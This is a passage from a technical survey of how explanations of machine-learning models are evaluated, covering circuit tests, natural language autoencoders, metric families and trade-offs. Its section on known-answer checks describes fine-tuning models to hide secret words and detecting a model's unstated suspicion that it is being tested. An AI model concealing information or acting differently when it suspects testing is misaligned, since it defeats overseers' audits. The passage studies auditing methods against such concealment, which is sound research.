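| Draft revised without testing its claims | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| Draft with its claims tested on the agent (FAX) | 0.46 | 0.97 |

Fluent text was no more accurate than the dashboard's raw outputs. FAX, Kim and colleagues' method, did much better because it tests claims by changing the game and running the agent. The benchmark scores explanations the same way, so FAX may have gained partly by describing simple reactions that are easy to check. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not give a rival method the same number of extra queries to the agent and did not test the explanations on people.

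Kim and colleagues also found the shortcut that Poché and colleagues describe. On familiar tabular datasets, where chance is 0.5, the language model without tools scored 0.74 and FAX scored 0.70. They then removed the number of prior crimes from the data on criminal defendants and retrained the model being explained. The language model's score without tools on that dataset fell from 0.78 to 0.54, which suggests that much of the original score had come from general knowledge about reoffending.

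Explanations can also make predictions worse. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour. The explanations helped weak predictors on new cases but misled strong ones, because the explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

### Testing a circuit by removing the rest of the network

A circuit is the part of a network that researchers believe performs a given task. It explains behaviour in terms of internal components instead of input features. Researchers commonly test three properties of a circuit. Let M be the whole network, C the circuit, and F the performance on the task when only a given set of components is working.

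- Faithfulness: the circuit performs like the whole network, so |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: the two still match after the same damage. For every set K of components in the circuit, |F(M without K) − F(C without K)| is small.
- Minimality: no component is idle. For every component v in the circuit, there is some set K whose removal makes v matter, so that F(C without K) is well above F(C without K and v).

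Here "faithfulness" has a narrower meaning than usual, close to the sufficiency of a rationale. The lender's formula shows why faithfulness in this sense isn't enough. We can treat the formula as a network with three paths, each carrying one feature to the comparison, and remove a path by setting it to 0. F is A's rating. In practice, researchers average over many inputs.

| Circuit | Faithfulness gap | Largest completeness gap | Idle component |
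|---|---|---|---|
| Path 1 | 0 | 0.49 | None |
| Path 2 | 0.02 | 0.51 | None |
| Paths 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Paths 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | Path 3 |

A circuit with only path 1 reproduces A's rating perfectly. But if path 1 fails, the whole network still returns 0.49 through path 2, while the circuit returns 0. The completeness test detects the missing backup, and the minimality test detects the unused path 3. Only the circuit with paths 1 and 2 passes all three tests.

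As with exact Shapley values, the number of sets doubles with each added component, so for a large circuit testers can try only some sets and may miss a backup. The replacement value matters here too. If it is 0.50 for each credit score instead of 0, the completeness gap for path 1 falls from 0.49 to 0, and the test no longer reveals the backup.

A more direct check uses networks whose mechanism is known. Programmers can compile a short program into a network's weights, so they know which components carry out each step. They can count how many of those components a circuit-finding method reports and how many others it wrongly includes. For the lender, this would show that path 1 alone is missing something even if nobody thought to damage it. Like other hand-built models, compiled networks may differ from trained ones.

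Researchers can teach a behaviour to a more realistic network by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. They then know what they taught the model, but usually not which components produce the behaviour. Such models are more useful for testing methods that describe what a network represents.

### Translating internal activity into text

As a language model processes a word, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together to put activations into words. One turns an activation into a text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which they measure as the fraction of variance explained:

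FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction / average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

An FVE of 1 is perfect. The autoencoders that they evaluated reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

A good reconstruction does not show that the text explains anything. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a text can pick out the right activation without correctly stating what that activation does. Anyone could reconstruct A perfectly from the applicant data (0.51, 0.49, 0.80) without learning that the lender ignores the third number.

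Researchers can test an activation's role by changing it. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The autoencoder's text at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, before the model wrote the second. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the text and changed related words to match. They turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's state. When the change was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the intervention worked only about half the time. This is evidence that the text described a plan the model was using.

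In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked texts from four publicly released autoencoders against the passages the model was reading. They found that 76% to 93% of the individual claims were unsupported or contradicted. For example, where a passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, the text gave "Kristopher Ellis" and two other names. Yet a language model that saw only the autoencoder's text could pick the true continuation of the passage from ten options at least 96% of the time.

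A claim without support in the passage may still be true of the activation, as with the planned rabbit, which was not in the prompt. But invented names are hard to defend this way, and the training does little to discourage them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges each claim separately, on both whether it is true of the activation and whether it is grounded in it, because a lucky guess could be true without being grounded.

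### Checks with known answers

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tests whether descriptions of a model's activations help with auditing, using verifiable facts. Bazzani and Mossing gave documents to Qwen3-8B and asked about the writer's age group or native language, or the period of a book. For almost every wording of the question, the model answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the document itself. The descriptions therefore contained information that the model did not report when asked directly.

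An adapted version of the hint test gave Qwen3-8B 30 questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. If the model answered the last question wrongly, a judge decided from the autoencoder's text whether the mark had caused the error. Asking the question again without the mark showed whether the judge was right. Scores on this test stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 rounds of training. Scores for identifying a book's period and for naming the technique behind a mathematical answer rose at first and then declined, even as reconstruction kept improving. This is strong evidence against using reconstruction alone to judge such explanations.

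Secret words are another source of known answers. Researchers fine-tune a model to keep a word out of its outputs, then test whether a method can find the word in the model's activations. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) ran this test on activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An oracle's stated numerical confidence was useless for judging whether its answer was right, but agreement among twenty sampled answers was a much better guide.

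Success with planted secrets may not carry over to ordinary behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change another model's behaviour. Its predictions were no better when it could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. The natural language autoencoder's text usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but explicitly connected them for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

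Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted secret stands out because it appears nowhere in the prompt, whereas the cause of ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt. If so, secret-word tests overstate how well these tools explain ordinary behaviour. The tools may still help find things that don't appear in a conversation, such as a model's unstated suspicion that it is being tested.

### Continuity when the explanation is text

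For a language model, continuity would mean that explanations give the same reasons for two prompts with the same meaning. But trivial rewording can change the model's output for no apparent reason, such as changing the name of a story's heroine from "Sarah" to "Anna". Karvonen and colleagues excluded such cases. A fair test could keep only the paraphrases that leave the answer unchanged, as some stability metrics for attributions do.

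Several of the results above come close to measuring continuity, but none shows how much a model's stated reasons change when someone rewords the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased their autoencoder's texts, reordered the points in them and translated them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. This suggests the texts contain little hidden code, but the test changed the explanation, not the prompt. They also found that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the texts for neighbouring words, but neighbouring words are not paraphrases of each other. Agreement among an oracle's twenty answers measures consistency rather than continuity, because the activation stays the same.

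Such a test would also need a way to decide whether two texts give the same reasons. "The first score set your rating" and "The second score set your rating" differ by one word, so they would be nearly identical by a measure of similar wording. But they name different scores, so as explanations for A and B they differ as much as the gradients (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0).

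## Which metrics measure which property, and how well

Researchers measure faithfulness with very different procedures, such as scrambling a model's weights or deleting words from a review. Comparing a heatmap with a marked region can measure either faithfulness or plausibility, depending on how someone chose the region. Dembinsky and colleagues tried to sort out which metrics measure which properties. They found 362 publications that proposed a new metric or a variant of one, collected more than 400 metrics from them, and grouped metrics that work in similar ways into 41 families.

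They assigned families of metrics to properties based on how the metrics work, without running them. The assignments therefore describe what each metric should measure if it works as intended. A few studies have since checked whether some of the metrics measure what they should.

### Five levels of intervention

Each family also has a level, which records how far the tester interferes with the model or the data:

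1. The tester looks only at the explanation, or compares it with the input. An example is counting the features that get credit.
2. The tester also looks at the model's outputs or internal values but changes nothing. Comparing a surrogate's predictions with the model's belongs here.
3. The tester changes the input and runs the model again, as in removal tests.
4. The tester changes the model, for instance by scrambling its weights or retraining it.
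5. The tester needs specially prepared data, or a model with known workings.

Tests at the first three levels can examine an explanation that somebody received. For example, a lender could run a removal test on A's own explanation. Tests at the last two levels show how an explanation method performs on an altered model or on prepared data, which is useful for choosing a method but provides less information about A's case.

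The table counts the families at each level that contribute fully to each property. Five families contribute fully to two properties, so some rows add up to more than the number of families.

| Level | Families | Faithfulness | Plausibility | Continuity | Parsimony | Consistency | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Explanation only | 13 | 2 | 8 | – | 4 | – | 2 | – |
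| 2. Observing the model | 13 | 6 | 3 | – | 1 | 2 | – | 1 |
| 3. Changing the input | 7 | 4 | – | 4 | – | – | – | – |
| 4. Changing the model | 6 | 4 | – | 2 | – | – | – | – |
| 5. Prepared data or model | 2 | 2 | 1 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Total | 41 | 18 | 12 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Faithfulness is the only property with metric families at every level. Every family of continuity metrics requires an intervention, because the tester must compare the original input or model with a second one. A tester can usually judge parsimony and plausibility using only the explanation and the input or output.

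A property can have many families of metrics and still be hard to measure. Faithfulness has 18, partly because nobody has found a measure that everyone accepts. Efficiency has only one because timing is enough for most purposes. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that one strong metric may capture a property better than several weak ones. Few of the metrics have a threshold for a good score, so they are mostly useful for comparing explanations with each other or with a random one.

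### The main families

This table covers about half of the families, including all the larger ones. The last column counts the publications that proposed a metric in the family, not those that used one.

| Family | Example | Level | Property | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the explanation | Number of features with credit | 1 | Parsimony | 51 |
| Minimality of a counterfactual | Size of the change in income | 1 | Parsimony and plausibility | 25 |
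| Input coverage | Share of applicants that some rule covers | 1 | Coverage | 8 |
| Agreement with another method | Similarity to SHAP | 2 | Plausibility, partly faithfulness | 19 |
| Difference from random explanations | Significance test | 2 | Faithfulness | 15 |
| Agreement of a surrogate's outputs | Share of matching predictions | 2 | Faithfulness | 34 |
| Validity of a counterfactual | Whether the change alters the decision | 2 | Faithfulness | 18 |
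| Repeated runs | Variation between runs of LIME | 2 | Consistency | 11 |
| Changed settings | Variation between baselines | 2 | Consistency | 6 |
| Running time | Seconds per explanation | 2 | Efficiency | 34 |
| Predicting the effect of changes | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation | 3 | Faithfulness | 10 |
| Removal guided by the explanation | AOPC, deletion, comprehensiveness, sufficiency | 3 | Faithfulness | 75 |
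| Similar inputs | Local Lipschitz stability, max-sensitivity | 3 | Continuity | 19 |
| Attacks on the input | Altered image with a new heatmap | 3 | Continuity | 10 |
| Scrambled weights | Parameter randomisation test | 4 | Faithfulness | 5 |
| Shuffled labels | Data randomisation test | 4 | Faithfulness | 2 |
| Retraining | ROAR | 4 | Faithfulness | 10 |
| Attacks on the model | New weights, same predictions, new explanation | 4 | Continuity | 4 |
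| Datasets with a known answer | Pointing game, CLEVR-XAI, FunnyBirds | 5 | Plausibility or faithfulness | 119 |
| Models with known workings | Networks with weights set by hand | 5 | Faithfulness | 12 |

The literature is uneven. Half of the 41 families have five sources or fewer, and eight have only one. Tests for feature attributions are the most developed. For explanations in natural language, Dembinsky and colleagues found reported uses of only two families, although they think 15 more could be adapted.

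They left out four metrics. One measures how closely a heatmap resembles the input image, on the theory that a closer match is easier to understand, but a method that returned the image itself would get the best possible score.

### Where the assignments are uncertain

The largest family of metrics, which uses datasets with a known answer, is also the most important of those assigned to two properties. These metrics test plausibility if people supplied the answer and faithfulness if the data's design fixed it. Of the 119 sources, 69 use human annotations and 50 use synthetic data, so the most popular way of testing explanations measures plausibility more often than faithfulness.

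Actionability is another family of metrics fully assigned to two properties, plausibility and faithfulness. It checks whether a counterfactual includes only changes that a person could make. This is clearly related to plausibility, but it is hard to see how it relates to faithfulness. If a lender's model used age, "you would have got the loan if you were ten years younger" could be true of the model and still be useless to the applicant.

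Agreement with another method is also an uncertain case. Researchers often use SHAP as the reference because of its theoretical basis. Dembinsky and colleagues cite Kumar and colleagues' warning that checking one method against another may only pass on shared assumptions. For applicant A, a test that uses Shapley values as the reference would mark the gradient wrong, although both attributions are correct by their own definitions.

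The family for changed settings has a similar problem. It counts any variation in the explanation as a fault when the user changes a setting of the method, such as the baseline. At A, moving the baseline from 0 to 0.50 shifts all the Shapley credit to x1. But the credit is for the whole rating when the baseline is 0, and only for the small part above 0.50 when the baseline is 0.50. A reader should know that the setting matters, but ignoring the baseline would not make a method better.

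Two tests in one family can require opposite results. The family for scrambled weights includes a test by Kindermans and colleagues. The tester adds a constant to every input and adjusts the model to cancel it out. The model behaves as before, so the explanation should stay the same, whereas it should change after the weights are scrambled. Suppose the lender stores every credit score with 1 added, and subtracts 1 before comparing them. The gradient at A is still (1, 0, 0), so the gradient passes, but gradient-times-input changes from (0.51, 0, 0) to (1.51, 0, 0) and fails.

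### How to test a metric

If each metric measures the property assigned to it, metrics of the same property should rank explanations in roughly the same order and agree with each other more than with metrics of other properties. When we know which of two explanations is better, a metric should also give that one the better score.

We seldom know how well a metric measures a property. According to *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023), a tester can check a model's predictions against the correct labels, but usually has no correct explanation to check an explanation against. A metric takes that unchecked explanation as its input, so nobody can check its output either. The paper concludes that without a known answer one can't establish a metric's validity, meaning whether it measures the intended property. One can still study its reliability,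 meaning whether it gives similar results under similar conditions.

Reliability is a much weaker requirement than validity. A metric that gave every explanation a score of 7 would be perfectly reliable but useless. But an unreliable metric can't be valid, at least for the purpose at hand, so a reliability test can rule metrics out.

### Real explanations against random ones

When the correct explanation is unknown, metrics can be tested on pairs in which one explanation is very probably better than the other. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) paired explanations from established methods with explanations made of random numbers. The study was motivated by conflicts between metrics, which it illustrated with four explanations of why a model judged the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well"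 to be positive. LIME ranked first on one faithfulness metric and last on sufficiency, while the reverse was true of an explanation that scored each word by the effect of removing it.

They defined a metric's diagnosticity as the probability that it scores the more faithful explanation of a pair higher:

diagnosticity = P( metric scores u above v, given that u is more faithful than v )

They estimated it by drawing 8,000 pairs for each combination of three text datasets and two classifiers. The classifiers were BERT, a language model from 2018, and a small convolutional network (CNN). In each pair, u came from LIME, word removal, the gradient or Integrated Gradients, and v gave every word a random score between 0 and 1. The table shows the results averaged over the three datasets, along with the average number of model runs needed for each score.

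| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity, as a correlation | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87.1 |
| Correlation of importance with probability | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87.1 |
| Share of words to remove before the class changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39.4 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the class | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

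Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which combine high diagnosticity with few model runs. The recommendation is reasonable, but the diagnosticity percentages are hard to interpret on their own.

The low diagnosticity in the last row comes mostly from ties. The metric gives a yes-or-no score, and removing a single word seldom changes the class, so most pairs of explanations get the same score, which diagnosticity counts as a failure. This makes the metric nearly useless for comparing two explanations, but it doesn't mean that the metric prefers random explanations nine times out of ten.

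Ties also limit the diagnosticity of better metrics. Suppose a tester compares the gradient at A with random attributions, using comprehensiveness for the top feature alone. Removing x1 lowers the rating by 0.02, and removing x2 or x3 has no effect. A random attribution ranks x1 first a third of the time, and in those cases it ties with the gradient. The diagnosticity is therefore 67%, even though the metric never scores a random attribution above the gradient.

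Another difficulty is the assumption that an established method beats random numbers. Chan and colleagues argue that this is very likely, because such methods at least use the model, and they prove that if the assumption fails in a small share of pairs, the estimate is off by at most that share. But the share may not be small, since in the watermark tests by Zhou and colleagues, even the best method put only 69% of its attribution in the right region, against 40% for a random heatmap. A metric score of 77% would be mediocre if the assumption always held, but excellent if real explanations were worse than random ones in a fifth of the pairs, because even a perfect metric would then score only 80%.

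The comparison may also favour removal metrics. LIME and word removal both delete words and record the model's response, much as comprehensiveness does. An explanation built that way will tend to beat random numbers on such a metric, even when the model's output changes only because the text is damaged.

### Scores before and after a harmless change

Hedström and colleagues avoid comparing explanations with a right answer. Their framework, MetaQuantus, changes the input or the model's weights and records what happens to a metric's scores. A change is minor if the predicted class stays the same, such as noise of at most 0.001 on each pixel. A change is disruptive if the predicted class changes. A good metric should hardly react to minor changes and should react strongly to disruptive ones. The overall score is the average of four parts, each between 0 and 1:

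- how similar the metric's scores are before and after a minor change, as the p-value of a statistical test
- how often explanation methods keep their rank after a minor change
- how different the scores are before and after a disruptive change, as 1 minus the p-value
- how often the original explanation gets a better score than the one made after a disruptive change

They applied this to ten metrics, two from each of five Quantus categories. The table gives the results for ImageNet photographs, along with the properties from Dembinsky and colleagues. The last column shows how often the methods kept their ranks after a minor change, with separate figures for changes to the input and to the weights.

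| Metric | Property | Overall score | Ranks kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-flipping (removal in order) | Faithfulness | 0.70 | 0.71, 0.72 |
| Parameter randomisation | Faithfulness | 0.70 | 0.97, 0.95 |
| Faithfulness correlation | Faithfulness | 0.48 | 0.34, 0.33 |
| Sparseness | Parsimony | 0.64 | 0.87, 0.86 |
| Complexity (entropy) | Parsimony | 0.56 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Local Lipschitz stability | Continuity | 0.62 | 0.92, 0.90 |
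| Max-sensitivity | Continuity | 0.61 | 0.94, 0.92 |
| Difference between classes | Plausibility | 0.60 | 0.94, 0.96 |
| Mass accuracy | Plausibility | 0.58 | 0.75, 0.77 |
| Pointing game | Plausibility | 0.54 | 0.90, 0.94 |

In the ImageNet experiment, after a change too small to matter, faithfulness correlation ranked the explanation methods on a given image no more consistently than chance. The experiment compared three methods, so random shuffling would leave each at the same rank a third of the time. The inconsistency probably arises because the metric removes randomly chosen sets of pixels, which makes its score vary from run to run even on the same image. Bhatt and colleagues warned about this when they proposed the metric.

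Hedström and colleagues also report that no metric was optimal, since none scored 1. This counts less against the metrics than it might seem, because a total near 1 was practically out of reach. Their statistical test detects consistent shifts in the scores. If a minor change raises scores as often as it lowers them, the p-value averages about 0.5, whether the scores moved a little or a lot. Seven of the ten metrics got between 0.45 and 0.59 on the part that used minor changes. That part also could not reveal the trouble with faithfulness correlation, which scored about as well on it as pixel-flipping.

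The requirement to react to disruption makes sense for faithfulness but not for every property. In one of the two settings, max-sensitivity gave the original explanation a better score than the disrupted one only 2% of the time. The framework counts this as a failure, but a disrupted model can easily have more stable explanations. When the lender's weights change from (1, 1, 0) to (0.3, 0.4, 0.9), x3 determines A's rating by a wide margin. The gradient's max-sensitivity within 0.1 of A then correctly falls from 1.41 to 0, because there is no longer a tie nearby. The overall scores are therefore fair for comparing two faithfulness metrics, but poor for comparing a faithfulness metric with a continuity metric.

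### Whether faithfulness metrics agree

Tomsett and colleagues reported in 2020 that metrics disagree with each other, and Klein and colleagues reported the same more recently. Both studies are background to *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), which ran 13 explanation methods and 17 metrics on four document-reading models and eight datasets. The models classified documents, labelled the words in forms and receipts, or answered questions about a page. Depending on the model, the input was the text alone or the text with its layout and the page image.

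For each pair of faithfulness metrics, they calculated the rank correlation of the results across all datasets, models and methods:

| Metric | Agreement with other faithfulness metrics |
|---|---|
| AOPC | Strong |
| Area between removal curves | Strong |
| Sufficiency | Strong |
| Faithfulness estimate | Strong |
| Faithfulness correlation | Strong |
| Sensitivity-n | Moderate, about 0.5 to 0.65 |
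| Monotonicity correlation | Weak, and only with the faithfulness estimate |
| Monotonicity, yes or no | None |
| Infidelity | None |

The area between removal curves compares removing the most important features first with removing the least important first. The faithfulness estimate and sensitivity-n compare attributions with how much the output changes when features are removed.

These results are more encouraging than those of the earlier studies, since five metrics with different formulas ranked methods in much the same way. One of the five was faithfulness correlation, whose rankings had been close to chance in MetaQuantus. The two results are compatible because MetaQuantus compared rankings image by image, while Saifullah and colleagues averaged scores over a whole dataset before ranking the methods, so random errors largely canceled out. They also removed whole words and image patches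 instead of single pixels, which may have helped. If this is right, faithfulness correlation can be a sound way to choose between explanation methods but a bad way to judge whether a particular explanation is faithful.

In the document experiment, faithfulness correlation and sensitivity-n ranked methods very similarly whether the tester removed 20%, 40% or 60% of the features. In the two-score model, by contrast, removing two features instead of one reversed the result. The document experiment didn't test anything like single-feature removal with these two metrics, so it doesn't show that such reversals are rare.

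Agreement among the five metrics is good evidence only if they could have disagreed, and they share most of their procedure. They remove the same groups of features, replace them with the same baselines and use the same model output. If the model reacts strangely to a page with half its words masked, that will affect all five scores.

The explanation methods used these baselines too. Occlusion, which scores features by how much the output falls when it hides them, ranked as the most faithful method overall. It may deserve that ranking, but it performs nearly the same operation as the metrics used to evaluate it.

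Saifullah and colleagues chose baselines by trying several replacements for each type of input and keeping the one that reduced the model's performance least. They reasoned that a larger drop probably meant the input looked unnatural. But this rule can also select a replacement that removes very little information. For the first lender, replacing both of A's scores with 0.50 lowers the rating by 0.01, while replacing them with 0 lowers it by 0.51. The rule would select 0.50, leaving a drop of only 0.01 to explain.

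Three parsimony metrics that use only the attribution correlated moderately with one another, at about 0.54 to 0.66. A fourth, effective complexity, correlated very weakly with two of them and not at all with the third. This fits the levels in the map, because effective complexity changes the input and reruns the model, so it depends on both the model and the length of the explanation.

### Unreliable metrics or different questions

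When two metrics of the same property disagree, one may be broken or too noisy to use, or both may work but measure different things under one name. Shanklin and colleagues, who showed that three faithfulness criteria can each produce a different winner on the same input, favour the view that the criteria measure different things. Saifullah and colleagues conclude that infidelity and yes-or-no monotonicity are unreliable. A low correlation between metrics is consistent with either view, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

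The most direct evidence about a metric is whether it gives different explanations different scores. Yes-or-no monotonicity gave a score of 0 most of the time, because even a small irregularity in the curve makes an explanation fail. Infidelity gave nearly identical scores to every method except the two based on attention weights. A metric that so often gives different explanations the same score is unlikely to correlate with anything, so we need not assume that it measures some other aspect of faithfulness.

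These verdicts apply to particular versions of the metrics. Chan and colleagues scored monotonicity as a correlation instead of a yes or no, and that version was among their better metrics. Saifullah and colleagues used a form of infidelity that adds noise directly to each type of input, without grouping the features into words and patches as their other tests did. With whole features removed, infidelity clearly separates the gradient from the Shapley attribution at A, at 0.120 against 0.060 for the two credit scores. The result from Saifullah and colleagues is therefore a good reason not to use the noisy version on document models, but not much of a reason to abandon infidelity's formula.

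Repeating a metric helps as well. Random error shrinks when the tester averages over more inputs or more random samples, whereas a difference in meaning stays the same however much data there is. There is a standard formula for this in psychological testing. If r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of each metric with itself on a repeat run, and the errors are independent, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂)

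Suppose repeated measurements with one metric correlate at 0.6, and repeated measurements with another correlate at 0.7. Even if the two metrics measured the same thing, they would correlate with each other at only about 0.65. The moderate correlations for sensitivity-n could therefore reflect a real difference or just noise, and we can't tell which without knowing how well each metric correlates with itself. Errors from procedures the metrics share, by contrast, make them look more alike than they are.

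A third kind of evidence is whether the disagreement follows from the design. At A, the winner under Infidelity changes for reductions of about 0.04. This change follows directly from Infidelity's formula, so noise can't explain it.

Models with known workings can provide the clearest test, and Chan and colleagues suggest linear regression for future work. Linear models are especially useful here because the rival definitions of importance largely agree on them. The second lender averages the two credit scores, so A's rating is 0.50, of which x1 contributes 0.255 and x2 contributes 0.245. With a baseline of 0, removing one feature at a time and the Shapley calculation both give exactly those amounts. The gradient is (0.5, 0.5, 0), and multiplying it by the input gives the same amounts. Infidelity is 0 for all three, whether the tester's changes are large or small.

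Comprehensiveness and sufficiency must also agree for this lender. Removing x1 lowers the rating by 0.255, and keeping only x1 lowers it by 0.245. The two falls add up to 0.50 for any rationale, so a higher comprehensiveness always means a lower, and so better, sufficiency. If the two metrics ranked rationales differently on such a model, the tester would have computed them incorrectly. For the first lender, who takes the higher score, the metrics can disagree without any such error, as they did for the rationale "x1".

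A tester could start with a model that adds up its features, then gradually add interactions between them. If the metrics disagree from the start, that suggests at least one is faulty or noisy, whereas disagreement that appears only with the interactions suggests that they measure different properties. A metric that passes this test may still fail on a large network, where removing features produces inputs unlike the training data. A linear model can't reveal that weakness because it treats familiar and unfamiliar inputs the same way.

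Saifullah and colleagues report correlations within the faithfulness group and within the parsimony group. These show that some metrics in a group move together, but testing whether the groups measure separate properties also requires correlations between them. For example, if AOPC correlated as strongly with sparseness as with sufficiency, some of the apparent agreement about faithfulness could arise because the metrics score short explanations as better.

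## Measuring and satisfying several properties at once

Finding an explanation that is faithful, continuous and short is difficult for two reasons. The properties may conflict, so that no explanation of a given model has all of them. Even when they don't conflict, someone has to choose an explanation based on several scores, and the choice can depend on how they combine those scores. Better metrics might help with the scoring, but they can't remove a real conflict between the properties.

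### A trade-off in the two-score model

In *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024) turn four properties into losses, which are numbers to be minimised. The properties are faithfulness, robustness (their word for continuity), low complexity (parsimony) and smoothness. An explanation is smooth if similar features, such as neighbouring pixels, get similar attributions. Their method looks for the attributions with the lowest weighted sum of these losses. They state that no explanation can be the best on all four properties unless the model is linear.

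If faithfulness means matching the gradient, only the gradient is perfectly faithful. Perfect continuity, in their sense, requires the same attribution at every input. An explanation can have both only if the gradient never changes, which makes the model linear. Even a linear model doesn't allow all four properties, because the complexity loss adds up the sizes of the attributions and is lowest when every feature gets zero. The second lender averages the two scores, so the gradient is (0.5, 0.5, 0) for every applicant. That attribution is perfectly faithful and continuous, but an attribution of all zeros would be less complex.

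Applicants A and B show the trade-off in numbers. Let a and b be their attributions for the two credit scores, leaving out x3, which gets zero throughout. The gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and λ is the weight on continuity:

loss = ‖a − (1, 0)‖² + ‖b − (0, 1)‖² + λ‖a − b‖²

The loss is lowest where its derivatives with respect to a and b are zero:

a − (1, 0) + λ(a − b) = 0

b − (0, 1) + λ(b − a) = 0

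Adding the equations gives a + b = (1, 1), and subtracting them gives (1 + 2λ)(a − b) = (1, −1). The average of the two attributions therefore stays at (0.5, 0.5) whatever the weight, while the difference between them shrinks as λ grows:

a = (0.5, 0.5) + (0.5, −0.5) / (1 + 2λ)

| λ | Attribution at A | Attribution at B | Faithfulness loss | Continuity loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 2 |
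| 1 | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.67) | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Very large | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |

This calculation counts the pair A and B once. Tadesse and colleagues' formula counts it in both orders, which has the same effect as doubling λ.

Expressed as rates, the Shapley attribution is about (0.52, 0.50) at A and (0.50, 0.52) at B, with a faithfulness loss of 0.96 and a continuity loss of 0.0008. The weighted loss with λ = 25 gives almost exactly the same result. On this view, preferring the Shapley attribution to the gradient means putting a high weight on continuity.

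But that view depends on treating the gradient as the standard of faithfulness. Tadesse and colleagues also use another definition, in which the attributions multiplied by the input values should add up to the model's output. The attribution (0.51, 0.51) does this for both applicants, because each applicant's scores add up to 1 and both ratings are 0.51. Since both applicants also share the same attribution, both losses are zero and the conflict between A and B disappears. The conflict returns if we add a third applicant whose scores are 0.51 and 0.20. This applicant has the same rating and first score as A but a different second score, so a shared attribution would have to give the first score a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0. For B, those weights would give 0.49 instead of 0.51. Whether there is a trade-off, and how severe it is, can therefore depend on the formulas and the inputs.

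### What smoothing costs

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that an explanation's robustness depends on the model's robustness. A robust model gets robust explanations without losing faithfulness. For other models, smoothing makes explanations strictly more robust but may make them less faithful. They prove that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad and support the theory with experiments on six explanation methods.

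Smoothing can reduce faithfulness, but it doesn't always. It made the lender's gradient somewhat less accurate, but it improved continuity and lowered infidelity for Yeh and colleagues' digit classifier.

Smoothing attributions with more noise, as in SmoothGrad, can also reduce faithfulness without improving continuity. Tadesse and colleagues found this for a model that adds up the cubes of its features. The gradient for each feature is 3x², and averaging it over noise with variance σ² gives 3x² + 3σ². Every attribution moves away from the true gradient by the same amount, so the differences in attribution between inputs stay the same. For a model that adds up exponentials, averaging multiplies every attribution by the same factor, which is greater than 1, so both faithfulness and continuity get worse.

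### Advice that has to change direction

A refused applicant may want to know what to change. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, show that this use of attributions can be incompatible with continuity. They treat an attribution as a direction in which to move the input. The user can move the input by at most a distance δ and wants a certain result, such as a rating at least τ higher. The attribution provides recourse if the user can get that result by moving in its direction. This requirement is lenient, because any successful direction will do, the length of the attribution doesn't matter, and the attribution can be anything if the user has no successful move.

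The theorem covers any goal that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the move. For every such goal, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both continuous and certain to provide recourse. The other conditions are mild. Some change in output must achieve the goal, an unchanged output must not achieve it, and the inputs must have room to move further than δ along some line.

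Their simplest example has one feature and the model f(x) = x². Suppose the user wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can move x by at most 1.2. At x = −0.5, moving left to −1.7 raises the output from 0.25 to 2.89, while moving right raises it to at most 0.49, so the attribution must be negative. By symmetry, it must be positive at x = 0.5. At every point between them, at least one direction works, so the attribution can't be zero. But a continuous attribution can't go from negative to positive without passing through zero.

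SmoothGrad gives 2x for this model. This is continuous, and it points in a successful direction everywhere except at x = 0, where it is zero even though moving in either direction would work. A failure at one point can matter in practice. Fokkema and colleagues describe an automatic check that accepts a portrait if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. The check measures contrast as a squared difference, so it has the same shape as x². For one rejected portrait, LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all gave flat maps, and none showed that a darker background would help.

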